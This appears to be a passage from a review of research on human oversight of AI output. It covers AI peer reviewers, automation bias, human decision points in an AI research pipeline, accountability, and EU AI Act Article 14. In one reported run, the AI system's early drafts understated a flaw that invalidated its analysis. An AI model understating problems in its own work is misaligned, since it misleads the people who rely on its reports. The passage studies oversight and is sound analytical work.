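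In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms as well as errors caught. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also gave the AI reviewers copies without planted errors. The best systems caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most of the twelve systems had a false alarm rate below 10%. AI models judged most of the results, so their own mistakes may have affected these figures.

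The choice of model made the largest difference, with gaps of about 50 percentage points between three leading models given the same instructions. Tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked. One system that had to fetch and read the papers an article cited caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the other models' training already covered that literature.

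False alarms can be hard to dismiss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of published papers. One scientist noticed that an AI had misquoted a paper and then declared the paper's claim incorrect. A reader would have had to look up the original sentence to catch the misquotation.

Some apparent false alarms are correct objections to mislabeled programs. Farrag found that AI reviewers that had to explain and fix faults rejected 20.3% of supposedly correct programs under the earlier study's labels, but 5.9% under corrected labels. Reviewers that gave only a verdict rejected 3.7%. If ten of 100 programs were faulty, asking for explanations and fixes would therefore add about two false alarms but also produce about nine repairs that pass the tests. That seems worthwhile, provided somebody checks the repairs, because some of the changes to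 correct programs broke them.

The second AI's review also depends on what it is shown. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with restaurant recommendations, long accounts of supposed checks led some models to reject more correct answers but hardly affected the two most advanced ones. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant's name sharply reduced these mistaken rejections. So a team should give the second AI clearly labelled evidence, and can probably leave out the first AI's description of how careful it was.

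#### Do people with an AI reviewer search less themselves?

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. These critics caught more bugs than paid contractors who reviewed it. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. People therefore helped mainly by rejecting the AI's false alarms, and seem to have caught few additional bugs themselves.

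*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested how 29 developers searched code for problems. Those who started from an AI-written review tended to concentrate on the places it flagged instead of searching the rest of the code. They reported more minor problems than developers who worked without AI, but not a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time.

By contrast, the three clinicians in *CARE* found more omissions on their own when software had flagged some. People may learn from a flag what kind of error to look for, or they may take it as a sign that the software has already checked.

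A team could avoid the problem by having people review the draft before they see the AI's comments, so that the comments can't influence their own search. This takes longer than letting them start from the AI's list, so it makes most sense where a missed error would be serious. If people catch almost nothing that the AI doesn't, the team may do better to let them sort its comments and use the time saved to look for errors the AI tends to miss, such as omissions.

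### Decisions reserved for a person

A team can pause the work partway through and have a person make particular decisions, instead of asking someone to approve a finished document. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests this on an AI system that does social science research, from choosing a question to writing the paper.

In the main experiment, the system ran 100 times on its own and 100 times under two restrictions. The first was that fixed computer code, rather than the AI, prepared the data and calculated the statistics. The second was that a person had to choose the research question and approve the method before the work could continue, and decide at the end whether to publish. Three experts rated the results without knowing which version had produced them, and found a critical failure in 72% of the unrestricted runs and 16% of the restricted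 ones.

Since the main experiment introduced both restrictions at once, Zhu and colleagues separated them in another 80 runs.

| Failed runs, of 20 | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code calculates | 4 | 7 |
| AI writes the code | 9 | 14 |

The human decisions seem to have helped in both rows, but with 20 runs in each cell, either difference could be due to chance. The evidence that they helped is much weaker than the fall from 72% to 16% suggests.

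Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed paper, which also favours the restricted version because the unrestricted version had no way to refuse. This rule is reasonable when the aim is to keep bad research out of circulation, but a person who refused every paper would have had a failure rate of zero. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 restricted runs lacked a credible method for showing cause and effect, but only 16 counted as failures. So at least 19 runs had this weakness without counting as failures, presumably in many cases because a person had stopped the paper. Experts who saw a record that ended in a refusal would also have known which version they were rating.

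We can't judge the people's decisions without knowing how many sound papers they refused. Zhu and colleagues also didn't measure how long the people took or what they looked at.

In one run, the system tried to estimate how a Chinese health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. A standard check showed that the two groups had already followed different trends before the scheme began, so the comparison couldn't isolate the scheme's effect. The AI's early drafts understated this problem, and the person at the last decision point refused to publish.

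Such decision points are meant to make people choose before they see a finished product, with nothing happening by default. Letters to patients could work the same way. For the sick child in Biro's experiment, the software could show the doctor only the parent's message and ask whether the child needs to be seen today. She might still get it wrong, but a fluent paragraph about stomach viruses would not have influenced her answer. Answering would take less time than writing the reply, but if a clinic added ten such questions to each letter, doctors would probably click through them.

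### Making somebody answer for the result

MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) calls the temptation to use AI for work that looks impressive but contains errors a "moral hazard", and proposes holding people accountable for their work. Accountability addresses the problem of a doctor who doesn't check because other people suffer the consequences of her misses.

Some experiments suggest that holding reviewers accountable keeps them checking. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students in a flight simulator showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Le and Kunz's experiments with AI-written posts also support this, but they are weaker evidence because they relied on how accountable people said they felt.

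Accountability can make people more willing to check, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. In a study by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for accuracy didn't help people who were checking emissions figures. But in Shaw and Nave's study, people solving puzzles rejected more wrong answers when they got both pay and immediate feedback.

Accountability can also cause false alarms, as with the two radiologists who felt compelled to follow up every spot the software had marked. If a hospital blames doctors for every miss but never for an unnecessary test, it should expect more unnecessary tests. Doctors who have to answer for every error also need enough time to look for errors, or the hospital will only have decided in advance whom to blame.

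#### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The Act covers some of the systems discussed here, such as software that marks students' work, but probably not a chatbot that helps a lawyer draft a brief.

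The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed purposes such as education and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Knowing about automation bias does little by itself to prevent it. The students in Skitka's study missed just as many unreported problems after automation bias was explained to them, and the experts who let planted errors pass in the study by Dong and colleagues knew that the AI could be wrong. A company that met the requirement with an hour of training would probably change little. The power to override an output also doesn't help someone who can't tell that the output is wrong.

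In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green makes the broader objection that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require. He argues that the policies make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who approved the output rather than on those who chose the system.

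One reply is that, besides human oversight, the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, so a person's signature can't make an unreliable system lawful. Abolishing the oversight duty would also leave the systems in place, and people harmed by a decision would lose someone who could reverse it.

Somebody has to check that human oversight is effective. Green proposes that a government agency should have to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the planned oversight is likely to work. The tests that Langer, Lazar and Baum describe could provide this evidence, but a checklist could not.
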